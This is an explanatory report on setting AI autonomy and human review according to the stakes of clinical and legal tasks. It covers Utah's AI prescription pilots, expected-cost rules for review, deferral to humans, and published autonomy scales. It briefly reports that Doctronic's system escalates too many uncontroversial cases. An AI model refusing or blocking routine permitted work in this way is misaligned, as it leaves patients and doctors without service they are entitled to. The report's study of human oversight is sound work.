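# Matching AI autonomy and reasoning strength to the stakes of clinical and legal work

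## Autonomy, reasoning effort, creativity and stakes

Clinics, hospitals, law firms and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of work, and the harm a mistake can do varies widely between tasks. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a request. An organisation that adopts one has to decide how much it may do without a person's approval, how much reasoning it should do before it answers, and how freely it may write.

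A clinic might use AI to send appointment reminders and to renew prescriptions for blood thinners, which prevent clots. If a reminder gives the wrong time, the patient arrives early or misses the visit. Front-desk staff usually find out the same day and book another slot.

The renewal is a real example. Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions through a chatbot, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, a list of 190 eligible drugs, includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription may bleed internally while taking one of these drugs. Patients may not volunteer such changes, and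 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives new kidney disease and a recent pregnancy as other examples. The patient's own doctor may not notice either, because other prescribers would learn of an AI renewal only if they looked for it, according to a critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026). A pharmacy can cancel the prescription, but this cannot undo a bleed that has already happened. For now, a doctor must approve every renewal in the pilot before it reaches the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

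Law firms have similar contrasts. When a partner asks a chatbot for twenty possible lines of argument to discuss with colleagues, the lawyers can discard the bad ones in a few minutes, though a good argument missing from the list is harder to spot. If the same chatbot writes a brief (the written argument a lawyer files with a court), an invented precedent may mislead the judge and damage the client's case. The opposing lawyer may well be the one who notices, and withdrawing the brief does not restore the court's trust.

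The American Bar Association (ABA), the national body of US lawyers, drew much the same line in its first ethics opinion on generative AI. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024) reported that the ABA told lawyers never to rely on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking, but said that less checking may be needed for a tool built for legal practice or a discrete task such as generating ideas. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* reads the opinion as requiring more checking for document review than for idea generation. A commentator in The National Law Review calls the ABA's guidance on lighter checking simply wrong. The guidance does combine two separate reasons for checking less, the type of tool and the type of task. A specialised tool may make fewer errors, but a false citation does the same damage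 regardless of which tool produced it.

### Three settings

Autonomy is what an AI system may do without a person approving each case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose a system's autonomy deliberately, independently of its capabilities.

Reasoning effort is how much intermediate working a model does before it answers. Many products let the user choose it.

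Creativity is how far a model departs from the most likely output, or from what its sources support. Training, the wording of the request, and temperature all affect it. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. The software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the more likely word rises to about 94% at 0.5 and falls to about 67% at 2. These probabilities do not measure truth, so the most likely word can be wrong.

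One task shows how the three can vary independently. An AI system writes a clinic's reply to a patient on apixaban who has asked whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

- The clinic can change autonomy alone. The system either holds the draft until a nurse approves it or sends it at once, and the model and the text are the same in both cases.
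- It can change reasoning effort alone. The model either answers straight off or first works through her medicines, age and kidney results, and a nurse reads the draft either way.
- It can change creativity alone, by telling the model to keep to the wording of the clinic's leaflet or to explain the matter in its own words.

A model's reasoning strength does not determine its autonomy. A strong model can be limited to giving advice, with no power to send anything. Feng and colleagues note that a capable system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined jobs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also separates the range of actions open to a system from its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. For example, software that can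 read a medication list but not write to it will not alter a prescription, however freely it plans.

IMDA also describes a company that sets both autonomy and reasoning according to stakes. Dayos, a Singapore software firm, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, the software proposes a fix, the requester confirms it, and an auditor checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the software works through a longer diagnosis, but an engineer must approve the fix. The software does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. At Dayos, then, the software has less authority to act on the requests that need longer reasoning. The published account gives cost savings but no error rates, so it is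 evidence that an organisation can separate the two settings, but little evidence that patients would be safer if a clinic did the same.

Usage data point the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions that customers' software took through the company's Claude models, and scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude did the scoring, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering.

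### What makes a task high-stakes

The stakes of a task are the harm that follows if a person or system acts on a wrong output. They depend on how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it reaches, and how long it goes undiscovered.

Severity and reversibility do not always go together. IMDA contrasts software that schedules meetings, where staff can easily correct an error, with software that emails people outside the organisation. But it also warns that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health, so even the clinic's reminder can sometimes cause harm. The severity of the same software error depends on whether the patient misses a physiotherapy session or a cancer scan.

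A software flaw recurs in every case with the same features, so the number of people it affects each day is multiplied by the number of days before someone discovers it. Suppose a system handles 200 renewals a day and gets one in a hundred wrong because it misreads a certain laboratory result. A check at the end of each day would find the flaw after two bad renewals, while a monthly check would find it after about sixty.

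The administrative label on a task is therefore a poor guide to its stakes. US health insurers often require a clinic to obtain authorisation before they will pay for a treatment, and clinics regard the paperwork as a clerical burden. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter written for academic medical centres, describes software that interprets the patient's record, matches it to the insurer's criteria and submits the request before any clinician has read the case. If the software leaves out an earlier treatment that failed, the insurer may refuse and the patient waits. The insurer already has the faulty request by the time anyone at the hospital looks at it. The chapter cites a federal rule that gives insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days for standard ones, so a bad submission can waste a week before an appeal begins. Its table of safeguards makes case-by-case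 review optional for "low-risk" authorisations, so someone must decide beforehand which requests are low-risk.

Prescription renewals raise the same difficulty. Utah called them "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics" when it announced the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The American Medical Association replied, in effect, that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Utah has also let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements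 could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Boyd's office approved the pilot and has reason to defend it, but he seems right about severity. A first prescription for an acne cream puts less at risk than the renewal of a blood thinner, even though writing a new prescription sounds like the bolder step.

Withholding AI can also do harm. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points to the provider shortages and costs that keep patients from renewing their prescriptions, and any calculation of expected harm has to include patients who go without their medicine.

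### Errors and the people who catch them

An agent is an AI system that plans several steps and uses tools, such as a records system or a legal database, to carry them out. Definitions vary, as IMDA acknowledges, but most include the use of tools. Doctronic's system is an agent because it checks a national pharmacy database and can send a refill order to a pharmacy, while a chatbot that only explains how to request a refill is not.

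A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its cited source does not support. It can mislead a reader in a conversation, though the reader may catch it, whereas an agent can use it as input to the next step and build later steps on it. A common remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use in its answer, such as the text of a judgment or a patient's latest results. Retrieval helps only if the documents are the right ones and up to date, and the model reports them faithfully. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent that works from a copy of the record some hours old and takes an action that would have suited the patient that morning.

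Organisations limit the damage with guardrails, risk tiers and escalation. A guardrail is a technical or procedural limit on what a system may output or do, such as Doctronic's exclusion of controlled substances and injections. A risk tier is a group of uses that have the same level of possible harm and therefore require the same safeguards, like the groups into which Dayos sorted its requests. Escalation means that the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's chatbot declined to renew a normally eligible prescription and passed the reporter to a video consultation. Boyd has said that the system escalates too many uncontroversial cases. That wastes doctors' time, but escalating too few is worse, because a case that the software wrongly treats as routine never reaches a doctor through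 escalation.

Approval before action means a person must authorise each case before the output takes effect. Under review after action, the system acts first and people later check all or a sample of the cases. Nolla's pilot moves from the first to the second. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then checks at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar progression for a refill service called August AI. If the 10% is a random sample, a single bad prescription has a nine in ten chance of going unreviewed, while a fault that recurs in twenty prescriptions has about an 88% chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling is therefore reasonably good at finding patterns but poor at protecting individual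 patients, a weakness that matters far more when the risk is internal bleeding than when it is dry skin. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after action only where staff can readily reverse the actions, the volume rules out individual approval, and there is a reliable way to flag anomalies before they do harm.

Requiring approval before action is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. According to the chapter, a clinician who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row will read the next one less carefully. If a reviewer almost never overrules the system, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and the override rate alone cannot show which. Checking is also harder in some fields. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that verifying output in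 law or medicine may take significant effort.

### The claim under test

The common view that creative or agentic models suit low-stakes work and raise risks in medicine and law combines three propositions, each of which could be true or false independently. Reputable sources express parts of this view, but none of those cited here asserts all of it. IMDA recommends human approval for final decisions in healthcare and law. Feng and colleagues consider the lowest level of autonomy well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's licensing board to preserve physician oversight of renewals. The ABA is less strict about using AI to generate ideas, which is close to the part about creativity.

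The claim about autonomy is that a system acting alone does more harm to patients and clients than the same system with a professional approving each case. This would not hold wherever the professional catches few of the errors. The claim about creativity is that a model given more freedom makes more false statements, which are tolerable in a brainstorm but not in a legal brief. This would not hold if most errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge or from bad sources, since lowering the temperature fixes neither. Reasoning effort is relevant because agents plan over many steps, and people often use "agentic" loosely for any model that reasons at length. The implied claim is that more reasoning brings more risk, but longer reasoning might equally expose a mistake that would go unnoticed in a quick answer.

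The claim also depends on the assumption that all medical and legal work is high-stakes, but the reminder, the brainstorm and the acne cream are exceptions. Because stakes vary by task, a fair test keeps the task fixed and changes one setting at a time.

Few studies manage that, and the available evidence is of very different kinds. Calculations of expected cost can show when human review is worthwhile, but they need error rates from other sources. Published scales of autonomy and risk record what regulators and researchers recommend, not whether the recommendations work. Tests of models can isolate the effect of reasoning or temperature on error rates, but they usually use set questions, and nobody acts on the answers. Experiments with doctors and lawyers can show whether people catch a machine's mistakes, at least when they know they are being studied. Deployed systems supply real cases,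 but the figures often come from the operator, and there may be no comparison group. Court records establish that particular errors reached a judge, but they cannot give an error rate because nobody counts the sound filings or the errors that everyone missed. Surveys record organisations' own accounts of their practices, which audits can check.

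## When the expected cost of error justifies human review

Whether human review of an AI system's output is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the output is wrong, the probability d that a reviewer catches a wrong output, the loss C if the error gets through, and the cost r of one review.

Without review, the organisation expects to lose p × C on each case. With review, it pays r every time, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − d) × C. Review is the cheaper course when r + p × (1 − d) × C is less than p × C, which simplifies to

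p × d × C > r.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives an equivalent condition. Autonomy enters the rule directly because it determines whether a reviewer sees the case. Reasoning effort and creativity affect p, and perhaps also d, if readers find errors harder to spot in long, fluent text. When review happens after the AI acts, d should count only the errors that the reviewer catches before they do harm.

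### Three invented cases

The figures in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| | Appointment reminder | Blood-thinner renewal | Citation in a brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it, d | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Loss if it passes, C | $20 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of one review, r | $3 | $15 | $25 |
| Loss that review prevents, p × d × C | $0.32 | $150 | $450 |
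| Loss that remains after review, p × (1 − d) × C | $0.08 | $100 | $50 |
| Value of C at which review breaks even | $187.50 | $5,000 | $556 |

Checking a reminder saves 32 cents and costs $3, so the clinic should send reminders unchecked. Errors are a quarter as common in the renewals, and the reviewer is worse at catching them, but review still saves ten times what it costs because C, the cost of an error, is much larger.

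The last row is useful because C is usually the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time AI saves, recommends reporting the cost of an error at which the decision changes, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. A missed cancer scan surely costs more than $187.50, so on these figures the clinic should check reminders for scans, even if it sends physiotherapy reminders unchecked.

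Human review can save more than it costs and still leave too much harm. In the renewal example, two prescriptions in every thousand are still wrong after review, an expected loss of $100 per renewal. The proper comparison is with a doctor who works without the system. If she makes a harmful mistake in 0.3% of renewals, her expected loss is $150 and the reviewed system is safer, but at 0.1% her expected loss is $50 and she is safer. A full comparison would also include the cost of her time and the harm to patients who go without medicine because she has no free appointments.

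Human review fixes an error only if someone notices it and then corrects it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the main US food-assistance programme, assumed that AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of those, which makes d 0.64. When the simulated staff corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the accuracy target through AI-flagged review alone, compared with 21 when staff corrected all of them, and the failed corrections still took up staff time.

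A reviewer can also introduce an error into a correct output. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an essay in the medical journal JAMA, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The simple rule leaves out this risk, which matters most when errors are rare, because nearly everything the reviewer sees is then correct. In the renewal example, a doctor who made an equally harmful change to 0.27% of the correct renewals would cancel the net benefit of review.

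The effort needed for review also varies. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if people review all its output when checking takes much less work than producing it, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but checking whether a legal argument is sound may mean repeating most of the research.

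Each review causes more delay when the reviewer is busy, since every minute on one case holds up the others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, included this delay in a mathematical model of a review queue. Their ideal reviewer skips any draft whose estimated chance of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In one illustrative example, risky drafts became more common, the queue lengthened, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer was neither lazy nor over-trusting, but still let more doubtful drafts through when more of them deserved review. A clinic that staffs its reviews for an average day should therefore expect weaker checking on its busiest days.

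A better AI model may not lead to fewer errors in the finished work. Lijo considers a worker who chooses how long to check each draft, where an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it escapes. Checking then pays only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the worker who minimises total time responds to a better model by checking for less time, so the work gets faster but about 0.85% of drafts still go out with errors. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, but misplaced trust makes the outcome worse under much weaker assumptions. In a small experiment with no human reviewers, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting model made errors one-tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given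 the true rate.

### Deferring the doubtful cases

So far the rule treats every renewal alike. A system that can estimate its chance of error on each case could decide the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for doing this in pattern recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. The expected cost of answering is then the chance of error, so the system should answer only when that chance is below c, meaning its confidence exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only when it is more than 80% confident.

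If the reviewer misses some errors, the confidence threshold for skipping review becomes 1 − r/(d × C), where r is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and C is the cost of an error. With the invented figures, the system should send a reminder unreviewed if it is more than about 81% confident, but a renewal only if it is more than 99.95% confident. A vendor that offers one threshold for every task will therefore set it wrongly for most of them.

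Later researchers relaxed Chow's assumptions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for declining vary from case to case, as it would if some referrals went to a nurse and others to a scarce specialist. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) belongs to a line of work in which the system can take into account the ability of the person who receives the case. The same paper contrasts this with selective classification, which sets no penalty for declining but limits how often the system may do it. Such a limit suits a hospital whose pathologists can read only a limited number of extra slides a day.

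All these methods trade accuracy against coverage, the share of cases that the system decides itself. They differ in the kinds of doubt they can detect. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the available information fits more than one answer, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers can signal only ambiguity. If a patient has a disease absent from the training data, such a model may choose a familiar diagnosis with high confidence, and a confidence threshold will not send the case for human review.

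Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a renewal system reports 99.97% confidence for a group of patients but is wrong about 1% of them. Under the rule, these renewals go out unreviewed, although a $15 review would have prevented an expected loss of $300 on each. Even if a language model's probabilities for individual words are well calibrated, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that they do not automatically yield a calibrated probability that the whole document is correct.

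Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue against relying on the AI's confidence alone, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and researchers have not agreed on the best way to compute a confidence score. They propose routing each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI's prediction, based on the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and clinicians.

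One example is COBIx, a tool that classifies images of large-bowel biopsies as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. These biopsies make up about a tenth of the tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30–40% of those biopsies are normal.

- Quality checks remove blurred slides and tissue from elsewhere in the body, which go to a pathologist.
- A history of transplantation also sends the case to a pathologist, because COBIx has not learned to recognise a rare complication of transplants.
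- If COBIx finds the biopsy abnormal, a pathologist reviews it however confident the tool is. Even a small area of suspected cancer is enough.
- If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal and the doctor who performed the endoscopy (the camera examination) also saw nothing wrong, the tool may issue the report alone.
- If the endoscopy looked abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide.

The endoscopy check is the most valuable part of the design because it comes from a different source. An overconfident tool can misread a slide without changing what the endoscopist saw. A renewal system could use a recent kidney test in the same way if it took the result from the laboratory rather than the patient's memory.

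Jia and colleagues describe a potential workflow but report no trial of it. They cite a retrospective study of breast-cancer screening in which a simpler form of deferral found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than radiologists working unaided, improving sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0%. They also acknowledge two drawbacks. Normal cases are usually the quickest to read, so removing a third of the slides would save much less than a third of the work, and trainees would have fewer normal slides to learn from.

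### Errors over many steps

If an agent takes 50 steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Similarly, if a brief has 20 citations and each is independently 95% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in per-step accuracy matter a great deal in tasks with many steps. The chance of finishing without an error falls below half at 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and at about 139 steps if each is 99.5% accurate.

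Errors are independent when an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, which is rarely true in practice. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on jobs of up to 20 dependent subtasks using simulated online services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, so it would complete about 35% of twenty-step chains if errors were independent. It actually completed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap exists because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. The rest is probably because errors cluster, so a model that does the start of a job correctly tends to do the remainder correctly too.

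A brief with twenty citations, each 95% likely to be correct, contains one false citation on average, whether errors are scattered across briefs or clustered in a few. In the extreme case of clustering, 95% of briefs would be perfect and 5% would have twenty false citations each. If the loss is proportional to the number of errors, clustering doesn't change the expected loss. But if a judge treats one false citation as seriously as twenty, clustering is better for clients overall because fewer briefs contain any errors.

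Dependence between steps can also increase the risk of error, because an agent may build on its own mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's edits to computer code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference.

A long job's success depends heavily on whether the agent corrects its errors. In a model by Wang and colleagues, an agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible at each later step. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about 60% of runs do. Real agents may recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B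 later recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps.

When a multi-agent system fails, the record of the run often already contains the evidence needed to recover. Wang's team used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failures, these figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes in general. The errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run, which is a reason to put a check early in a long task as well as at the end.

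Frequent checks can make very long tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) attributes its result to splitting the work into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Much clinical and legal judgement is hard to split this way, but citations can be checked one by one. If a lawyer looks up each of the 20 citations and catches 90% of the bad ones, the chance that the brief contains a bad citation falls from 64% to about 10%.

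### How many clean cases are enough

All of this requires an estimate of the error rate p, which is small for a good system. Suppose a clinic checks n renewals and finds no errors. If the cases are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%; any higher rate would make the result even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

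By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error exclude only error rates above about 1.2%. In Nolla's acne pilot, a physician must first approve the prescriptions for 100 patients. Even if every one of those prescriptions were right, the results would exclude only error rates above about 3%.

Such bounds may be low enough for a skin cream. For the hypothetical blood-thinner renewal, review is worth its cost unless the error rate is below r/(d × C), or 0.05%. The clinic would need about 6,000 consecutive renewals without an error to establish a rate that low. If it stopped reviewing after 250 error-free renewals, the true error rate could still be more than twenty times that threshold.

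The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers find every error and that the cases are independent. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, 250 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above about 2%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can badly understate the uncertainty. Similarly, 250 renewals for patients at one clinic, most of them on the same few drugs, provide less evidence than 250 drawn from across the state. When the vendor replaces the model, the count should arguably start again.

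### Objections to pricing harm

A clinic deciding whether to review blood-thinner renewals can use the break-even figure without pricing a life. It needs only to agree that a harmful error is worse than losing $5,000. This partly answers the objection, which many people will raise, that C has no meaningful value when the harm is a death or the months a client spends in jail because a lawyer missed an error. Treating the loss as infinite would not help, because every option carries some risk of death, including leaving the patient without the drug, and a rule that assigns infinite loss to all of them cannot choose between them.

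The break-even figure is less helpful for deciding whether the remaining harm is acceptable, because "an expected loss of $100 per renewal" sounds more tolerable than "two harmful errors per thousand patients". An organisation should also report the rate of harmful errors.

The expected cost of error is harder to estimate when severe harms are rare. The $50,000 in the example might be the average of many trivial errors and a few fatal ones. Suppose that one error in a hundred costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing. At an error rate of 0.5%, a severe error occurs once in 20,000 renewals, and a clinic would need about 60,000 renewals without one to confirm that the rate is no higher. No pilot of ordinary size can measure this rate, which dominates the calculation, so whoever supplies it is largely guessing.

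Averages also hide who bears the harm. An overall error rate of 0.5% could mean 0.1% for most patients and 4.1% for the 10% who have kidney disease. A run of 250 cases without an error would include about 25 patients with kidney disease, which is only enough to rule out error rates above about 11% for them. Reporting results separately for each group reveals this problem, but also shows how uncertain the error rates are for smaller groups.

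The organisation that pays for the review is rarely the one harmed by an error. If a clinic expects a harmful renewal to cost it $4,000 in claims and lost business, review costs the clinic more than it saves, even though the patient's loss is still $50,000. The formula gives the right answer only if C includes everyone's losses, and a regulator or a court may have to ensure that it does.

One reply to these objections is to set absolute limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lets a system act alone only if the upper confidence bound for each critical type of error is below a maximum that is set before testing and cannot be relaxed afterwards. Good average performance cannot make up for exceeding one of the limits. COBIx's rule that a pathologist must see every suspected cancer works similarly. A limit still implies a price for preventing errors.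 A clinic that spends $15 per renewal to cut harmful errors from five to two per thousand pays $5,000 for each error it prevents, even if it never calculates that figure. But a limit is public, and nobody can quietly loosen it in exchange for savings elsewhere.

Another approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This works when the worst outcomes differ. For example, read-only software cannot order the wrong drug, and a pilot program limited to skin creams is unlikely to cause a fatal bleed. But this rule doesn't help decide whether a doctor should review blood-thinner renewals, because a patient could die with or without the review.

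It is best to use limits and expected costs together, first ruling out arrangements that exceed the limits and then using the cost rule to choose among the rest. Sometimes no arrangement will remain. If a renewal system can stay within its limits only by referring more cases than the clinic's doctors can read, it should not act alone.

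## Published scales and risk tiers for setting AI authority

Once an organisation has worked out where review is worthwhile, it still has to write down what its software may do and when the software must hand a case to a person. Researchers, regulators and professional bodies have published many autonomy scales and sets of risk tiers for this purpose.

### Early scales

Autonomy scales and risk tiers are both older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater vehicles. At the first level, the person does the whole job. At the fifth, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at the seventh, it acts and then reports what it did. At the tenth, the computer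 decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which gives separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software could, for example, collect a patient's test results unaided while a doctor still chooses the drug. A designer would first consider how each level affects the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then consider the automation's reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be. The last two are close to p and C in the cost rule, though the model has no formula for combining them.

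In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a grid in *Software as a Medical Device* that ranks software by impact, from category I (lowest) to category IV (highest).

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
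| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It counts as driving management if it guides the next step, for example by sorting urgent cases from routine ones, and as informing management if it only adds to what the doctor considers.

The grid has no axis for human approval, but approval can move software from one column to another. If the condition behind a blood-thinner prescription counts as serious, software that sends renewals straight to the pharmacy belongs in category III, while software that prepares them for a doctor to approve arguably belongs in II. The grid also has no axis for error rate, so improving a product's accuracy does not change its cell.

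### Scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the part that the user plays.

| User's role | Division of work | Controls the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | User-managed planning; the user invokes or approves each action |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress |
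| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no |
| L4, approver | The agent involves the user only for approvals, missing credentials and problems it cannot solve | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can set |
| L5, observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

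They illustrate all five levels with the same request, model and tools. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. An L3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions, but warn that bored users may approve without reading. An L4 agent may also fail to recognise which of its own actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues expect the risks of L5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments such as simulations and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The second exception could apply in medicine wherever a doctor's supervision lowers accuracy.

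The scale fits clinics awkwardly because it treats whoever makes the request as the user. When a patient asks a chatbot for a prescription renewal, the patient is the user, but the approver has to be a doctor, who did not make the request.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, avoid this difficulty. Their scale for clinical software depends mainly on what the system can execute and whether a person authorises the particular case. They assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action within its workflow, so one product can hold several levels at once. For a patient on apixaban, the five levels might look like this:

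- **A0, informational support.** The software shows the doctor the latest kidney results.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends a renewal, and the doctor writes the order.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares an order that is ready to send, and the order goes nowhere until the doctor approves it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It sends renewals that meet set conditions, and nobody approves the individual case beforehand.
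- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the treatment over time, perhaps ordering blood tests and changing the plan as results arrive.

Liu and Liu mark two of the steps as boundaries. The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare orders that a system can execute. A doctor at A1 has to enter the drug and dose, which forces some thought, but one click is enough at A2, so Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the software starts to act without that authorisation. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, which uses levels from L0 to L5, also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical one, and places it at L3.

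Liu and Liu attach two documents to a level. The first, an "automation scope of practice", records what the software may do and under what conditions, just as a scope of practice in healthcare defines what a licensed professional may do. The second, an "autonomy safety case", links that authority to evidence from the place of use and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, for example because a laboratory connection stops delivering kidney results, the organisation withholds the action, lowers its level or suspends it.

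Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy case", in which a developer demonstrates that an agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body tests the claim and issues a certificate, which the developer must renew when the agent gains a new tool or moves to a new setting. The certificate could show that prescription renewal software always waits for a doctor, but it would not have to include evidence that the software's renewals are correct.

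Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen pass rate. If that rate were 95%, an agent that got one renewal in twenty wrong would qualify as fully autonomous, so whoever sets the rate has to base it on the stakes.

### One system on several scales

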